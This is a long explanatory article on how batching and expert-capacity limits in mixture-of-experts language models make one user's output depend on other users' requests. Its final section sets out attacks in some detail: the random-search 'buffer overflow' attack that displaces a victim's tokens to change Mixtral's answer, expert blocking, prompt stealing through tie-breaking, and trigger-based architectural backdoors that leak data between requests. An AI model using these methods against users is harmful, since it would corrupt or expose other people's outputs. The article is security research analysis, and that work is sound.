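# Batch dependence in mixture-of-experts models: how other users' requests can change an output

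## How sparse models route tokens and why servers batch requests

A large language model can return different answers to the same prompt even when the user has turned off every deliberate source of randomness. This is partly because a server usually processes requests from many users together, as a batch, and a request's output can depend on what else is in its batch. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many parallel sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks process that text.

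The variation is easy to produce. For its September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model. Even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove randomness, the lab got 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Users of commercial models should expect something similar. Anthropic warns developers in the *Method* entry on its Ruby library's temperature setting that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0.0.

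### Tokens, scores and greedy decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To choose the next token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with a four-entry vocabulary: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which gives about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

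A program that samples from these probabilities would look up the order about two times in three. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, so it would look up the order every time. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, and lowering it gives the highest-scoring token a larger share of the probability. Division by zero is impossible, so software usually treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.

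Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so a random seed has no effect. If two greedy runs produce different text, their logits must have differed at some step. In the toy case, the top token leads by more than a point, so a small disturbance would not change the choice. But when the top two scores nearly tie, a tiny change is enough to swap them. The model appends the chosen token to the text and continues from there, so after a swap at the 103rd token, every later step works from a different text.

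Hydari and Iqbal point out that a forward pass, one complete run of the model's calculations from input to logits, is deterministic only when the tokens, weights, input shapes and numerical environment all stay the same. If any of these changes, the logits can differ. The user of a hosted model supplies the prompt but controls little else on that list. The input shapes, for example, depend on how many requests the server is processing at once.

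### The mixture-of-experts layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens in the same request, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Each part has a residual connection, which means the model adds the part's output to the vector that went in instead of replacing that vector. If a part contributes nothing, the vector continues to the next stage unchanged.

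A mixture-of-experts layer has several parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of the single one. It also has a router, a small network that scores the experts for each token and so decides which of them process it. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, write the layer's output for a token vector z as

MoE(z) = Σ gᵢ(z) eᵢ(z)

where the sum runs over all n experts, eᵢ(z) is what expert i computes from the token, and gᵢ(z) is the weight that the router gives to that expert. The layer is sparse when most of the weights are zero, because the server can then skip those experts altogether. In practice the router keeps the k highest scores, drops the rest, and rescales the survivors with a softmax so that they add up to one.

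Suppose there are four experts with router scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. Top-k selection keeps the scores 2.0 and 1.0, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 0.73 e₁(z) + 0.27 e₂(z). The third expert contributes nothing, although its score is only 0.5 below the second expert's. If its score had been slightly higher than the second expert's, a network with different parameters would have supplied about a quarter of the mixture.

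*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral-8x7B, a model that is old by now but small enough to make a good example. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts and a router that picks two of them for each token. The model has 47 billion parameters, but each token uses only 13 billion. This design is attractive because a developer can add experts, and with them parameters, while the computation per token stays about the same.

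Jiang and colleagues found little evidence that Mixtral's experts specialise by subject. Scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy texts were spread over the experts in nearly the same proportions. The patterns they did find were more like grammar. Indentation in program code, for example, tends to go to the same experts. In the middle of the network, consecutive tokens share their first-choice expert about 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 12.5% by chance. Tokens therefore arrive at experts in clumps, which matters when an expert can accept only a limited number of them.

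The formula does not involve any other request. Jiang and colleagues say that the layer applies to each token independently, and attention reaches only the tokens of the same request. Mathematically, then, a Mixtral answer cannot depend on the other requests in its batch. Batch dependence arises where a working system departs from the mathematics.

### Why servers batch requests

Generating one token for one user uses a graphics processor (GPU) inefficiently, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then uses them on a single vector. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) gives the usual reasons for combining requests in one forward pass: it keeps the GPU busy and spreads memory and computation overhead over many users.

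Batching is especially important for sparse models. When Mixtral generates a token for one user, each layer fetches two experts' weights to process one vector. With 32 users generating at once, each layer has 64 assignments to spread over eight experts, so each expert's weights are used for eight tokens on average. The server must also keep all 47 billion parameters in memory, even though each token uses only some of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe sparse models as better suited to batched workloads.

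Older servers fixed a batch of requests at the start and ran it to the end. Because answers vary greatly in length, new requests had to wait until the longest answer in the batch was finished, as *APEX* (2024) explains. The Orca system (2022) instead chose the batch at every step, a method called continuous batching. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this method from the older one by the server's ability to adjust the batch between steps. A finished request leaves at once and a waiting one takes its place. According to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), all modern serving systems have adopted continuous batching, and the widely used open-source servers vLLM and SGLang use it by default.

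The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token (prefill), then adds one token per step (decode). The number of requests, the number of tokens, the mix of lengths, and the slot each request occupies can all change from one step to the next (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CoRun*). Some servers also process a piece of one user's prompt in the same pass as other users' decode steps. A 1,000-token answer typically takes about 1,000 forward passes, and the batch can be different in each one.

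Users cannot see the batch their request joins. It depends on who else sent a request at about the same moment, how long their prompts were, and how much of each answer has been generated. Hydari and Iqbal list batch composition and mixture-of-experts load among the conditions that setting a seed usually cannot hold constant on a managed service. People who run their own servers can control some of these conditions.

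### Run-to-run determinism and batch invariance

"Deterministic" can mean two things here, and a server can be deterministic in one sense but not the other. Run-to-run determinism means that the same complete batch gives the same result every time. Batch invariance means that a request gives the same result, down to the last bit, whatever else is in the batch. Zhao and colleagues' strict definition of batch invariance requires the same output for every batch size, set of neighbours and position in the batch.

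For example, a GPU might have to compute the sum a + b + c + d for one request. When the request is alone, part of the chip would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, there is enough work for both processors, so one of them adds the request's numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

The two sums are equal in exact arithmetic, but computers keep a limited number of digits, so the results can differ. If a machine rounds every result to three significant digits, and the numbers are 990, 10, 4 and 4, a request processed alone gets 990 + 10 = 1,000 and 4 + 4 = 8, which add up to 1,008 and round to 1,010. In the batch, the processor reaches 1,000, adds the first 4 to get 1,004, rounds that back to 1,000, and loses the second 4 in the same way. Each calculation is deterministic and gives the same result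 every time it is repeated, but the request still gets 1,010 when the server is quiet and 1,000 when it is busy.

Thinking Machines Lab showed the same thing with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bitwise identical results every time. But multiplying only the first row of a matrix gave a different result from multiplying the whole matrix and taking the first row of the product.

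This counts against the popular explanation that parallel hardware causes the variation because many processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the rounding varies at random. Some GPU operations do behave like that, but the lab argues that a language model's forward pass typically contains none of them, and that the nondeterminism users see comes mainly from the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. The server's input includes other users' requests, so no single user can see or repeat all of it.

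Measurements on whole models support this, at least for dense models, which have no experts. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same token sequences through the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, twice individually and then once in a batch of 32. The two individual runs gave identical results for all 32,640 next-token decisions, but batching changed the top-scoring token in 62 of them (0.19%). That rate is low, but a long answer contains many tokens, and changing one can alter the rest of the text. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the SGLang team reports 50 trials of one prompt at varying batch sizes on Qwen3-8B, also a dense model. The normal mode produced three or four distinct outputs, depending on which attention software the server used, while a mode designed for batch invariance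 produced only one.

In the Feynman test of a mixture-of-experts model, all 1,000 completions were identical when Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant versions of the GPU operations.

A test that covers only a few input sizes can miss batch dependence, however. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a version of their small model was batch-invariant by accident at certain input sizes. With sequences of 512 tokens, batches of 8, 16 and 32 all left the gap between the top two scores unchanged. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 also left it unchanged, but batches of 8 and 16 altered it at more than half of the steps.

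### Two ways for neighbours to matter

Some mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens an expert may process in one pass. When tokens from other requests in the batch have already filled an expert, a token routed to it either goes to another expert or skips expert processing, in which case its vector passes on through the residual connection. Both outcomes change the terms of the sum in the formula. The content of the other requests matters a great deal because their tokens determine which experts fill up.

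Rounding changes only the last digits of the result, not the formula. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a proposal for deterministic serving, these differences come from how the server carries out a token's own sums, not from the values of the other tokens in the batch. In a dense model, then, the number and length of the other requests can affect the result, but their content does not. In a mixture-of-experts layer, their content can probably matter too, because it helps determine how many tokens the routers send to each expert, and therefore the size of the batch that expert processes.

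Changes in the last digits of scores have no visible effect unless two scores are so close that their order reverses. A dense model under greedy decoding ranks scores once per token, when it picks from the vocabulary. Mixtral also ranks expert scores at each of its 32 routers before it makes that pick.

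## How requests compete for places at an expert

The mixture-of-experts formula does not limit how many tokens a router may send to the same expert. Developers of the first very large models of this kind added a limit by giving each expert a fixed number of places per forward pass. The software filled those places with tokens from the whole batch.

### Why experts have a limit

The limit began partly as a hardware constraint. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) trained language models on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. TPU software must fix the size of every array before the program starts, but the router decides where tokens go only while the program is running, so the developer has to guess how many tokens each expert will receive. If fewer arrive, the software pads the array with zeros, which wastes computation but leaves the result correct. If more arrive,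 the array has no room for the extra tokens.

A limit also spreads the work more evenly among the experts. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a 600-billion-parameter translation model on 2,048 TPUs, with the experts spread over the chips. They wanted to avoid a known failure in which a few experts receive most of the tokens and the rest get too little training. An overloaded expert also delays the whole step, because the other chips have to wait for it.

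The largest number of tokens an expert may process in one pass is its expert capacity. Hayes and colleagues write it as

capacity = round(kCBT / n)

where B is the number of requests in the batch, T is the number of tokens in each request, k is the number of experts per token, n is the number of experts in the layer, and C is the capacity factor. The batch contains BT tokens, which need kBT places between them, so kBT/n is each expert's share if the load is perfectly even. The capacity factor scales that share up or down. The formula comes from Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, who used it in an image classifier whose tokens are patches of a picture.

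In a layer shaped like Mixtral's, with eight experts and k = 2, a batch of eight requests of 12 tokens each has 96 tokens and needs 192 places, or 24 per expert on average. A capacity factor of 1 provides 24 places per expert, and a factor of 1.25 provides 30.

A token can go to a given expert only once, so 96 places per expert would always be enough here. This requires a capacity factor of 4, or n/k in general. Fedus and colleagues mostly compared models with 128 experts and one expert per token, so they would have needed a factor of 128 to guarantee that no expert overflowed. With fixed arrays, every expert would then have needed an array big enough for the entire batch, and nearly all of that space would have been filled with zeros.

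### How the places fill up

In token-choice routing, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts if they have room. The software lists the batch's tokens in a table, one request after another, with a row for each token and a column for each expert's score. It then assigns places in this order, which Hayes and colleagues call the vanilla strategy:

1. Starting at the top row, it sends each token to its highest-scoring expert, provided that expert still has a free place.
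2. When it has reached the bottom of the table, it goes back to the top and does the same with each token's second choice.
3. It repeats this until it has made k passes.

Every token's first choice takes priority over any token's second choice, and among choices of the same rank, earlier rows take priority over later ones. Riquelme and colleagues note that a token whose chosen experts are popular may get none of its choices while another token gets all of its own.

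The usual way to handle overflow is to drop the token. In the previous section's example, the layer's output was 0.73 e₁(z) + 0.27 e₂(z). Under the procedure in *GShard*, if the second expert is full, the output is 0.73 e₁(z), with no rescaling to make up for the missing term. If both experts are full, the layer adds nothing to the token's vector.

A dropped token stays in the text, but its vector lacks that expert's contribution. The next layer's attention carries the difference to later tokens in the same request, and the next router may send any of them to different experts.

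The alternative is to reroute the token to an expert with room. Fedus and colleagues tried this under the name No-Token-Left-Behind, sending each overflowing token to its second-best expert and repeating the process until almost every token had a place. It brought no measurable benefit, and they suspected that breaking the learned association between tokens and experts does harm. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), however, reports that moving overflow tokens to lightly loaded experts, instead of dropping them, raised the average score of Qwen1.5-MoE-Chat by 0.9%.

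### One request with three different neighbours

An example shows how the neighbours' content matters. A batch holds two requests, A and B, of four tokens each. The layer has four experts, k is 1 and C is 1, so each expert has two places. Only request A changes; request B comes second, and the router always chooses experts 1, 2, 4 and 4 for its tokens.

| Experts chosen for request A | Places A takes at experts 1, 2, 3, 4 | Result for request B |
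|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | First token dropped |
| 3, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 1 | Last token dropped |
| 3, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | No token dropped |

In the first row, request A fills expert 1 before the software reaches request B, so there is no room for B's first token. B's other three tokens fit. In the second row, one of A's tokens takes a place at expert 4, which leaves one place for B's last two tokens. In the third row, A's tokens leave enough room for all of B's tokens.

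The first row also shows that a token can overflow even when the layer has room. Expert 3 has a free place after the software drops B's first token. A system that kept rerouting the token would eventually send it there, however low its score for expert 3.

Both requests have the same length in all three cases, so batch size does not explain the differences. Randomness does not explain them either, because the layer is run-to-run deterministic, though it is not batch-invariant.

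The result for B on its own can't be treated as the correct one either. When B is alone, the batch has only four tokens, so each expert has one place. B's last two tokens both need expert 4, so the last one is dropped. This doesn't happen when B is batched with the third version of A, because capacity grows with the number of tokens in the batch.

### Order and grouping

If request B comes first, it takes all the places it needs. In the first case, expert 1 is then full when A's second token reaches it, and in the second case, expert 4 is full when A's last token reaches it. The batch contains the same two requests, but now A's user loses a token instead of B's.

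With k = 1, the request at the front of the batch can lose places only to its own earlier tokens. With k = 2, later requests can also take places from it, but only at its tokens' second-choice experts. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with two requests of two tokens each and two experts with two places each. If both tokens in the second request have expert 2 as their first choice, they fill it during the first pass. A token in the first request that has expert 2 as its second choice then gets no place there, even though it comes earlier in the batch.

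Tokens late in a request are also more likely to be dropped, a pattern that *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early family of open mixture-of-experts language models, calls "Drop-towards-the-End". For example, if an expert tends to receive newline characters and a text begins with many of them, they can fill the expert, and later tokens routed to it are dropped. The problem was worse on instruction-following data, probably because it differed from the text on which the router had trained. Fine-tuning the model on such data made no significant difference.

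Riquelme and colleagues proposed Batch Prioritized Routing, which assigns places to tokens in order of their highest routing weight instead of their position in the batch. With images, this tends to drop background patches, and their classifier stayed competitive with a dense one while processing only 15% to 30% of the tokens. But all the images in the batch compete, so some get more computation than others. On a shared language-model server, the method would favor requests whose tokens have the highest routing weights, instead of requests that come first in the batch.

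Competition can also be limited to part of a batch. Lepikhin and colleagues divided their batch of N tokens into G groups and gave each group 2N/(G·E) places at each of the E experts. The groups filled their places independently, so a token competed only within its own group. The pseudo-code in *Switch Transformers* likewise counts places separately on each processor core. In such a system, a request competes for places only with requests on the same core.

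Putting each request in its own group would end the competition between users. In the example above, each group would then have one place per expert, and request B would lose its last token whatever request A contained. That would be a worse result for B than when it shared a group with the third version of A.

### The capacity factor, then and now

A higher capacity factor makes tokens less likely to lose their places. With C = 1.5, the example has three places per expert, and request B keeps all its tokens in all three cases. If request A sent three tokens to expert 1, however, B's first token would still lose its place. Such losses become impossible only at C = 4, when every expert has room for all eight tokens.

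The original systems ran much closer to the limit. *GShard* sent each token to at most two experts, and its capacity of 2N/(G·E) amounts to a factor of 1. Riquelme and colleagues used 1.05 by default in training and described this as a small amount of slack. Fedus and colleagues compared 1.0, 1.25 and 2.0. Cutting the factor from 2.0 to 1.0 made their base model about 16% faster to train (1,000 examples per second instead of 860), and its quality after 100,000 steps was only slightly lower. Developers chose these settings in 2020 and 2021 for training, where no user was waiting for a particular answer, so they are not evidence of how today's servers are set up. Mixtral's default implementation has no capacity limit.

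Estimates of token overflow depend on what is measured. Fedus and colleagues, who trained with a penalty for uneven loads, typically saw under 1% of tokens dropped. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, found that some experts in token-choice models exceeded their capacity by 20% to 40%. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of all tokens and the second describes only the most overloaded experts.

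We can't infer much about serving from either, because serving batches can be far smaller. If a router spreads tokens uniformly at random over eight experts, one expert per token, with a capacity factor of 1, only about 0.1% of tokens overflow in a batch of a million, because chance differences nearly average out. In a decode step with 32 tokens, the average is about 18%. Real tokens arrive in clumps, which should increase the overflow. Taken literally, the formula also breaks down for very small batches. One user generating one token on a Mixtral-shaped layer with C = 1 would get 0.25 places per expert, which rounds to zero, so a server that used the formula would need to set a minimum.

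*Capacity-Aware Inference* reports that a capacity limit removed 12% of tokens in OLMoE-Instruct, a finished model. Skipping the 10% of experts with the lightest loads removed only 2% of tokens but damaged performance much more. Some places evidently matter far more than others, so a user can't judge from the drop rate alone how much an answer may have changed.

### Expert-choice routing

Zhou and colleagues proposed turning the selection around. The table of scores is the same, but the software works down each column instead of along each row, so that each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. This is expert-choice routing. The number of tokens that each expert takes is

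K = BLγ / N

in the notation of Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*. B is again the number of requests, L is the number of tokens in each, N is the number of experts, and γ is the capacity factor. Here the capacity factor means the average number of experts per token, so γ does the job that kC did in the earlier formula. Zhou and colleagues normally set it to 2, so that they could compare their models fairly with *GShard*'s two experts per token.

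The advantage is that every expert gets exactly K tokens without a balancing penalty. Zhou and colleagues matched the training quality of the *GShard* method in fewer than half the steps, and each *GShard* step was 20% slower.

Expert choice evens out the load across experts, but some tokens are then taken by more experts than others. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that several experts often take the same token while no expert takes certain others. No expert overflows, but a token that no expert takes is treated the same as a dropped one, even though papers on expert choice sometimes describe the method as free of dropped tokens.

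A token gets a place at an expert if its score reaches the cut-off, which is the Kth-highest score in that expert's column. Any token in the batch can move the cut-off. In the example of requests A and B, suppose γ = 1, so K = 2. Suppose also that expert 4's scores for B's last two tokens are 0.40 and 0.30, and every other token scores lower there. Expert 4 takes both. If one of A's tokens is then changed so that it scores 0.45 at expert 1 and 0.35 at expert 4, expert 4 takes the tokens with 0.40 and 0.35, and B's last token loses its place.

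Expert 4 wasn't the best match for A's token, so under token choice with k = 1 the token would have gone only to expert 1. Under expert choice, every token is a candidate at every expert, so a change in one neighbouring request can move the cut-off at all N experts at once. Adding or removing a request also changes K.

Position in the batch now matters only when two tokens have exactly the same score and one place is left. Their order can then decide which token gets it. Yona and colleagues used this tie-breaking to recover another user's prompt from a modified model.

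### How later tokens influence earlier ones

Expert choice has a related defect that appears even with only one user. A model that writes one token at a time has to predict each token without seeing what follows. During training, the software processes whole texts in parallel, and the attention mechanism hides later tokens from earlier ones. Expert choice leaks some of that hidden information. If a later token scores highly at an expert, it can take an earlier token's place there, and the resulting change in the earlier token's vector is a clue about what comes next.

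Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, call this future-token leakage and estimate how much information it could carry. Let k be the average number of experts per token, n the number of experts, and R = k/n. In a text of T tokens, each expert picks RT of them. The logarithm, to base 2, of the number of possible picks gives the information in bits. Adding this up over the n experts and dividing by T gives the bits per token, and the result for one layer is more than

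k log₂((1 − R) / R)

Their example has 16 experts and an average of two per token, so R is 0.125 and (1 − R)/R is 7. The base-2 logarithm of 7 is about 2.81, and doubling it gives 5.6 bits per layer. Nine such layers give just over 50 bits per token. This is more than enough to identify the next token, since picking one from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits.

The routing pattern could carry this much information, but a model may not learn to use it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a two-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the chunk within which experts picked their tokens. A chunk of 8,192 tokens covered four training texts, one of 2,048 covered a single text, and one of 512 covered a quarter of a text. A smaller chunk should make the information easier to use, because each nearby token has more influence on which tokens the experts pick.

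With chunks of 512, the training loss (the model's prediction error) was about 10% lower than normal. To check whether small chunks alone could explain this, the researchers also shuffled the tokens before dividing them into chunks. The chunks were still small, but a token no longer competed with its neighbours in the text. The advantage disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from information about later tokens.

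The runs with larger chunks, of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, showed no such drop, so the experiment doesn't establish that models trained with selection over a large batch exploit the leak to any noticeable degree. Wang and colleagues were also arguing for a competing method, which adds a small bias to each expert's score and adjusts that bias according to the loads in earlier batches, so the current batch's tokens don't compete. With this method, the busiest expert's load in a one-billion-parameter model was 4% above the average, compared with 72% when they used a balancing penalty.

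Expert choice is awkward for text generation because whether a token makes the top k can depend on tokens that don't exist yet. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), which uses the same kind of selection to decide which tokens go through a block and which skip it, describes this problem and tests two solutions. One trains the router to score tokens above 0.5 if they would be selected and below 0.5 otherwise. The other trains a small extra network to predict whether a token would be selected. With either solution, the model can decide from the token's own vector during generation, so the decision doesn't depend on later tokens or on other requests.

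Selection over a whole batch doesn't distinguish between later tokens in the same request and tokens from other users' requests, so both affect a token in the same way. Diffusion language models, however, have no future tokens to leak, because they fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, argue that expert choice therefore suits these models better than token choice. Their expert-choice model reached a given training loss in 10.6 hours instead of 20.7. If a server ran such a model with selection over a batch of several users' requests, those requests would still compete for places.

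## The buffer overflow attack on other users' answers

When requests compete for places at an expert, one user's tokens can crowd out another's by accident. Hayes and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do this on purpose to change another user's answer. Their title refers to the buffer overflow, a classic software flaw in which a program writes more data into a fixed block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Excess tokens in a mixture-of-experts layer don't overwrite anything, but the expert does not process them.

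### What the attacker controls and sees

The attacker writes B − 1 of the B requests in a batch, and the victim writes the other. The attacker also chooses the order and always puts the victim's request last, which is the most exposed position under the vanilla strategy.

The attacker can run the same victim request many times, changing the other requests in the batch each time and reading the model's logits for the victim request. Hayes and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor its routing decisions. The attack works only if the model has a capacity limit and fills places in batch order. In the experiments, the model drops overflowing tokens instead of rerouting them.

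These assumptions are generous to the attacker. A customer of a commercial service normally sees only the response to their own request and can't control how the server arranges the batch. An attacker could get around part of this by submitting a copy of the prompt they expect from the victim, optimising their other requests against that copy, and sending the finished requests when the victim is likely to send theirs. They would still have to guess the prompt and land in the same batch, ahead of the victim. The researchers controlled the whole batch, so their results don't show how often this would work.

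### The search

Let y be the correct next token after the victim's prompt, and let p(t) be the probability that the model gives to token t at that point. The attacker tries to minimise

loss = p(y) − max p(t), taken over all tokens t other than y

The loss is the probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely incorrect token. If these probabilities are 0.26 and 0.20, the loss is 0.06. Once the loss falls below zero, greedy decoding picks the wrong token.

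The attacker lowers the loss by simple random search:

1. Fill the attacker's requests with random tokens from the vocabulary.
2. Run the batch and compute the loss.
3. Replace some of the attacker's tokens at random and run the batch again.
4. Keep the new version if its loss is the lowest so far, and otherwise go back to the best earlier version.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

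The search keeps any change that makes the correct token less likely. The loss doesn't refer to experts, so any expert overflow is a by-product. The attacker's requests don't need to be meaningful text.

### A wrong answer to 1 + 1

The main experiment used Mixtral-8x7B and the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", which is 12 tokens long. Seven attacker requests of the same length brought the batch to 96 tokens. Mixtral normally has no capacity limit, so Hayes and colleagues added one of 38 tokens per expert, a capacity factor of about 1.6.

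Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9%, with "1" next at about 20%. The researchers attributed the low probability for such an easy sum to using the base model, which has no instruction tuning, without worked examples in the prompt. They also checked that the capacity limit alone did not change the model's answer.

The search ran for 1,000 iterations, each replacing five tokens in every attacker request, or 35 of the attacker's 84 tokens. At the start, the second expert held 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. At iteration 60, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, displacing the victim's token. The loss of that expert's contribution and the routing changes it caused in later layers made "1" the most likely next token. By the end of the run, "1" was ahead by about one percentage point.

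An even router would have sent 21 of the attacker's tokens to each expert, but 37 of the random starting tokens already went to this one. The expert was exactly full before the search began, and the attacker needed only one more place, which took about 60 tries to get. The paper doesn't report how often random neighbours, or ordinary requests from other users, would have displaced the same token without any search. So it is hard to tell how much the optimisation contributed, and the experiment may be as much evidence of accidental interference as of a deliberate attack.

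### Capacity, position and other prompts

Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack with six capacity factors. The numbers of places below follow from the capacity formula.

| Capacity factor | Places per expert (96 tokens in the batch) | Did the attack cause an error? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | Yes |
| 1.6 | 38 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 48 | No |
| 2.4 | 58 | No |
| 3.2 | 77 | No |
| 4.0 | 96 | No |

The success at 0.8 isn't surprising. Eight experts with 19 places each can take 152 assignments, but the batch needs 192, so at least 40 fail whatever the attacker sends. A large share of these failures are likely to be the victim's, because the victim is at the end of the batch.

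At a factor of 4, no expert can overflow, so the attack had to fail. The failures at 2.0, 2.4 and 3.2 are weaker evidence that the attack can't work. The attacker has 84 tokens, which would fill even an expert with 77 places if the router sent nearly all of them there. The table shows only that this random search didn't find a batch that changed the answer, and the researchers expect random search to be extremely inefficient.

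Later work suggests that tokens of this kind are easy to find. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RepetitionCurse* that a prompt that repeats one token sends nearly all of its tokens to the same few experts, in Mixtral and several newer models. This requires no optimisation or knowledge of the model. The attacker can't choose which experts fill up, but that may not matter much. If one or two of Mixtral's eight experts were full in each of its 32 layers, most of the victim's tokens would probably lose a place at an expert in at least one layer. Huang and colleagues wanted to slow servers down, so they measured delay and didn't test whether answers changed. Nobody seems to have tried repeated tokens against a model with a capacity limit, and until someone does, it would be unwise to treat a factor of 2 as a safe threshold.

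The victim's position in the batch also mattered. When the researchers put the victim first, the search failed to cause an error. Being first doesn't guarantee protection, because the attacker could still compete for the victim's second-choice places.

An attacker who has to tailor the batch to one exact prompt is not much of a threat, so Hayes and colleagues batched the requests they had optimised against "1+1=" with two other sums. For "2+2=", the probability of the correct answer fell by 1.5%, but the model still answered 4. For "4+4=", the probability of the correct answer fell by 1.8%, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 4.

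They call this anecdotal evidence, which seems right. They tried only two prompts, each differing from the original in just the two digits, so similar routing was to be expected. They hoped the test would show that an attacker could block the experts that a whole type of task relies on, such as arithmetic or translation. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's experts show little specialisation by subject, which counts against this, at least for Mixtral. An attacker might block an expert that handles digits or punctuation, but that would affect many requests unrelated to arithmetic.

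### Blocking a chosen expert

In a separate experiment, Hayes and colleagues tried to keep the victim's tokens out of one expert, the third in the first mixture-of-experts layer. They replaced the loss with a count of the victim's tokens that this expert processed, and gave each expert room for 20 tokens. The expert initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens. Within 28 iterations, the search found a set of attacker requests that displaced all six.

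This attack was quicker than the main attack and displaced more tokens, probably in part because the search got direct feedback on what it was trying to change. The tighter limit must also have helped, because 20 places is below the even load of 24, so some tokens would have overflowed without an attack.

This version is a white-box attack and requires more access, because the attacker has to watch the model's internals to count the tokens at an expert while building the requests. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model could do that offline. The experiment measured lost places in the buffer rather than wrong answers, so it shows that an attacker can cut a request off from a particular expert, but not how that would affect the response.

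### How much weight the result can bear

The main experiment shows that the attack is possible, for which one example is enough. In a model with a capacity limit and order-based assignment, the content of other requests in the batch can change the victim's most likely next token.

The paper gives much less evidence of how serious the problem is. Hayes and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop as a proof of concept in a "toy experimental setting". They had altered the vulnerable model, and the attack failed when they ran it on Mixtral's default routing.

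The victim's prompt was also easy to attack, since the correct answer led by only about six percentage points. If the model had given "2" a probability of 95%, changing the answer would have taken a much bigger disturbance. The paper doesn't test such a case or follow the effect through a full response. Its experiment covers one forward pass over eight prompts of equal length, whereas a server with continuous batching can have a different mix of requests at every step. An attacker there might get many chances to disturb a long answer, but would have less control over each one.

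*Switch Transformers* and similar systems dropped tokens by position during training, but doing so in a finished model hurts performance even without an attack, which is another reason to doubt that operators would run a model this way. *Capacity-Aware Inference* reports an average score of 64.0 on eight benchmarks with no capacity limit, apparently for the open model OLMoE. Dropping the latest tokens first cut the average to 60.8 at a capacity factor of 2.0 and to 55.1 at 1.5. Dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores instead gave averages of 64.0 and 63.1 at the same capacity factors.

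So an operator who wanted a limit would have a good reason to drop tokens by score, even apart from security. But an attacker could still displace the victim's tokens with higher-scoring ones.

Hayes and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack is a practical risk to deployed models. They suggest developing stronger, gradient-based attacks, which would use the model's derivatives to choose tokens. They also suggest measuring how much a model's output varies when the software drops tokens at each layer or sends them to random experts. If the output barely changes, an attacker has little to gain from filling experts.

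### Later attacks on shared batches

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the attack, and no stronger version of it against a language model with token-choice routing. In the closest follow-up, Yona and colleagues (the same three researchers plus Nicholas Carlini) switched to expert-choice routing and stole the victim's prompt instead of changing the answer. Other researchers have produced much larger effects on shared batches, but under different conditions.

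In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) call the leakage found in the earlier work inefficient. Their attacker can edit the model's computation graph before deployment. A prompt that begins with a secret trigger then makes the model copy data from one request's batch slot to another's. This lets the attacker read the victim's output or replace it entirely, and it works every time the trigger fires. The attack also works on dense models because it doesn't depend on expert routing. But an attacker who can edit the model has far more power than one who can only send requests, so the result doesn't make the original attack any more plausible.

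The same team scanned models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found more than 200 that let information pass between requests unintentionally. The cause was dynamic quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision using a scale that depends on the current data.

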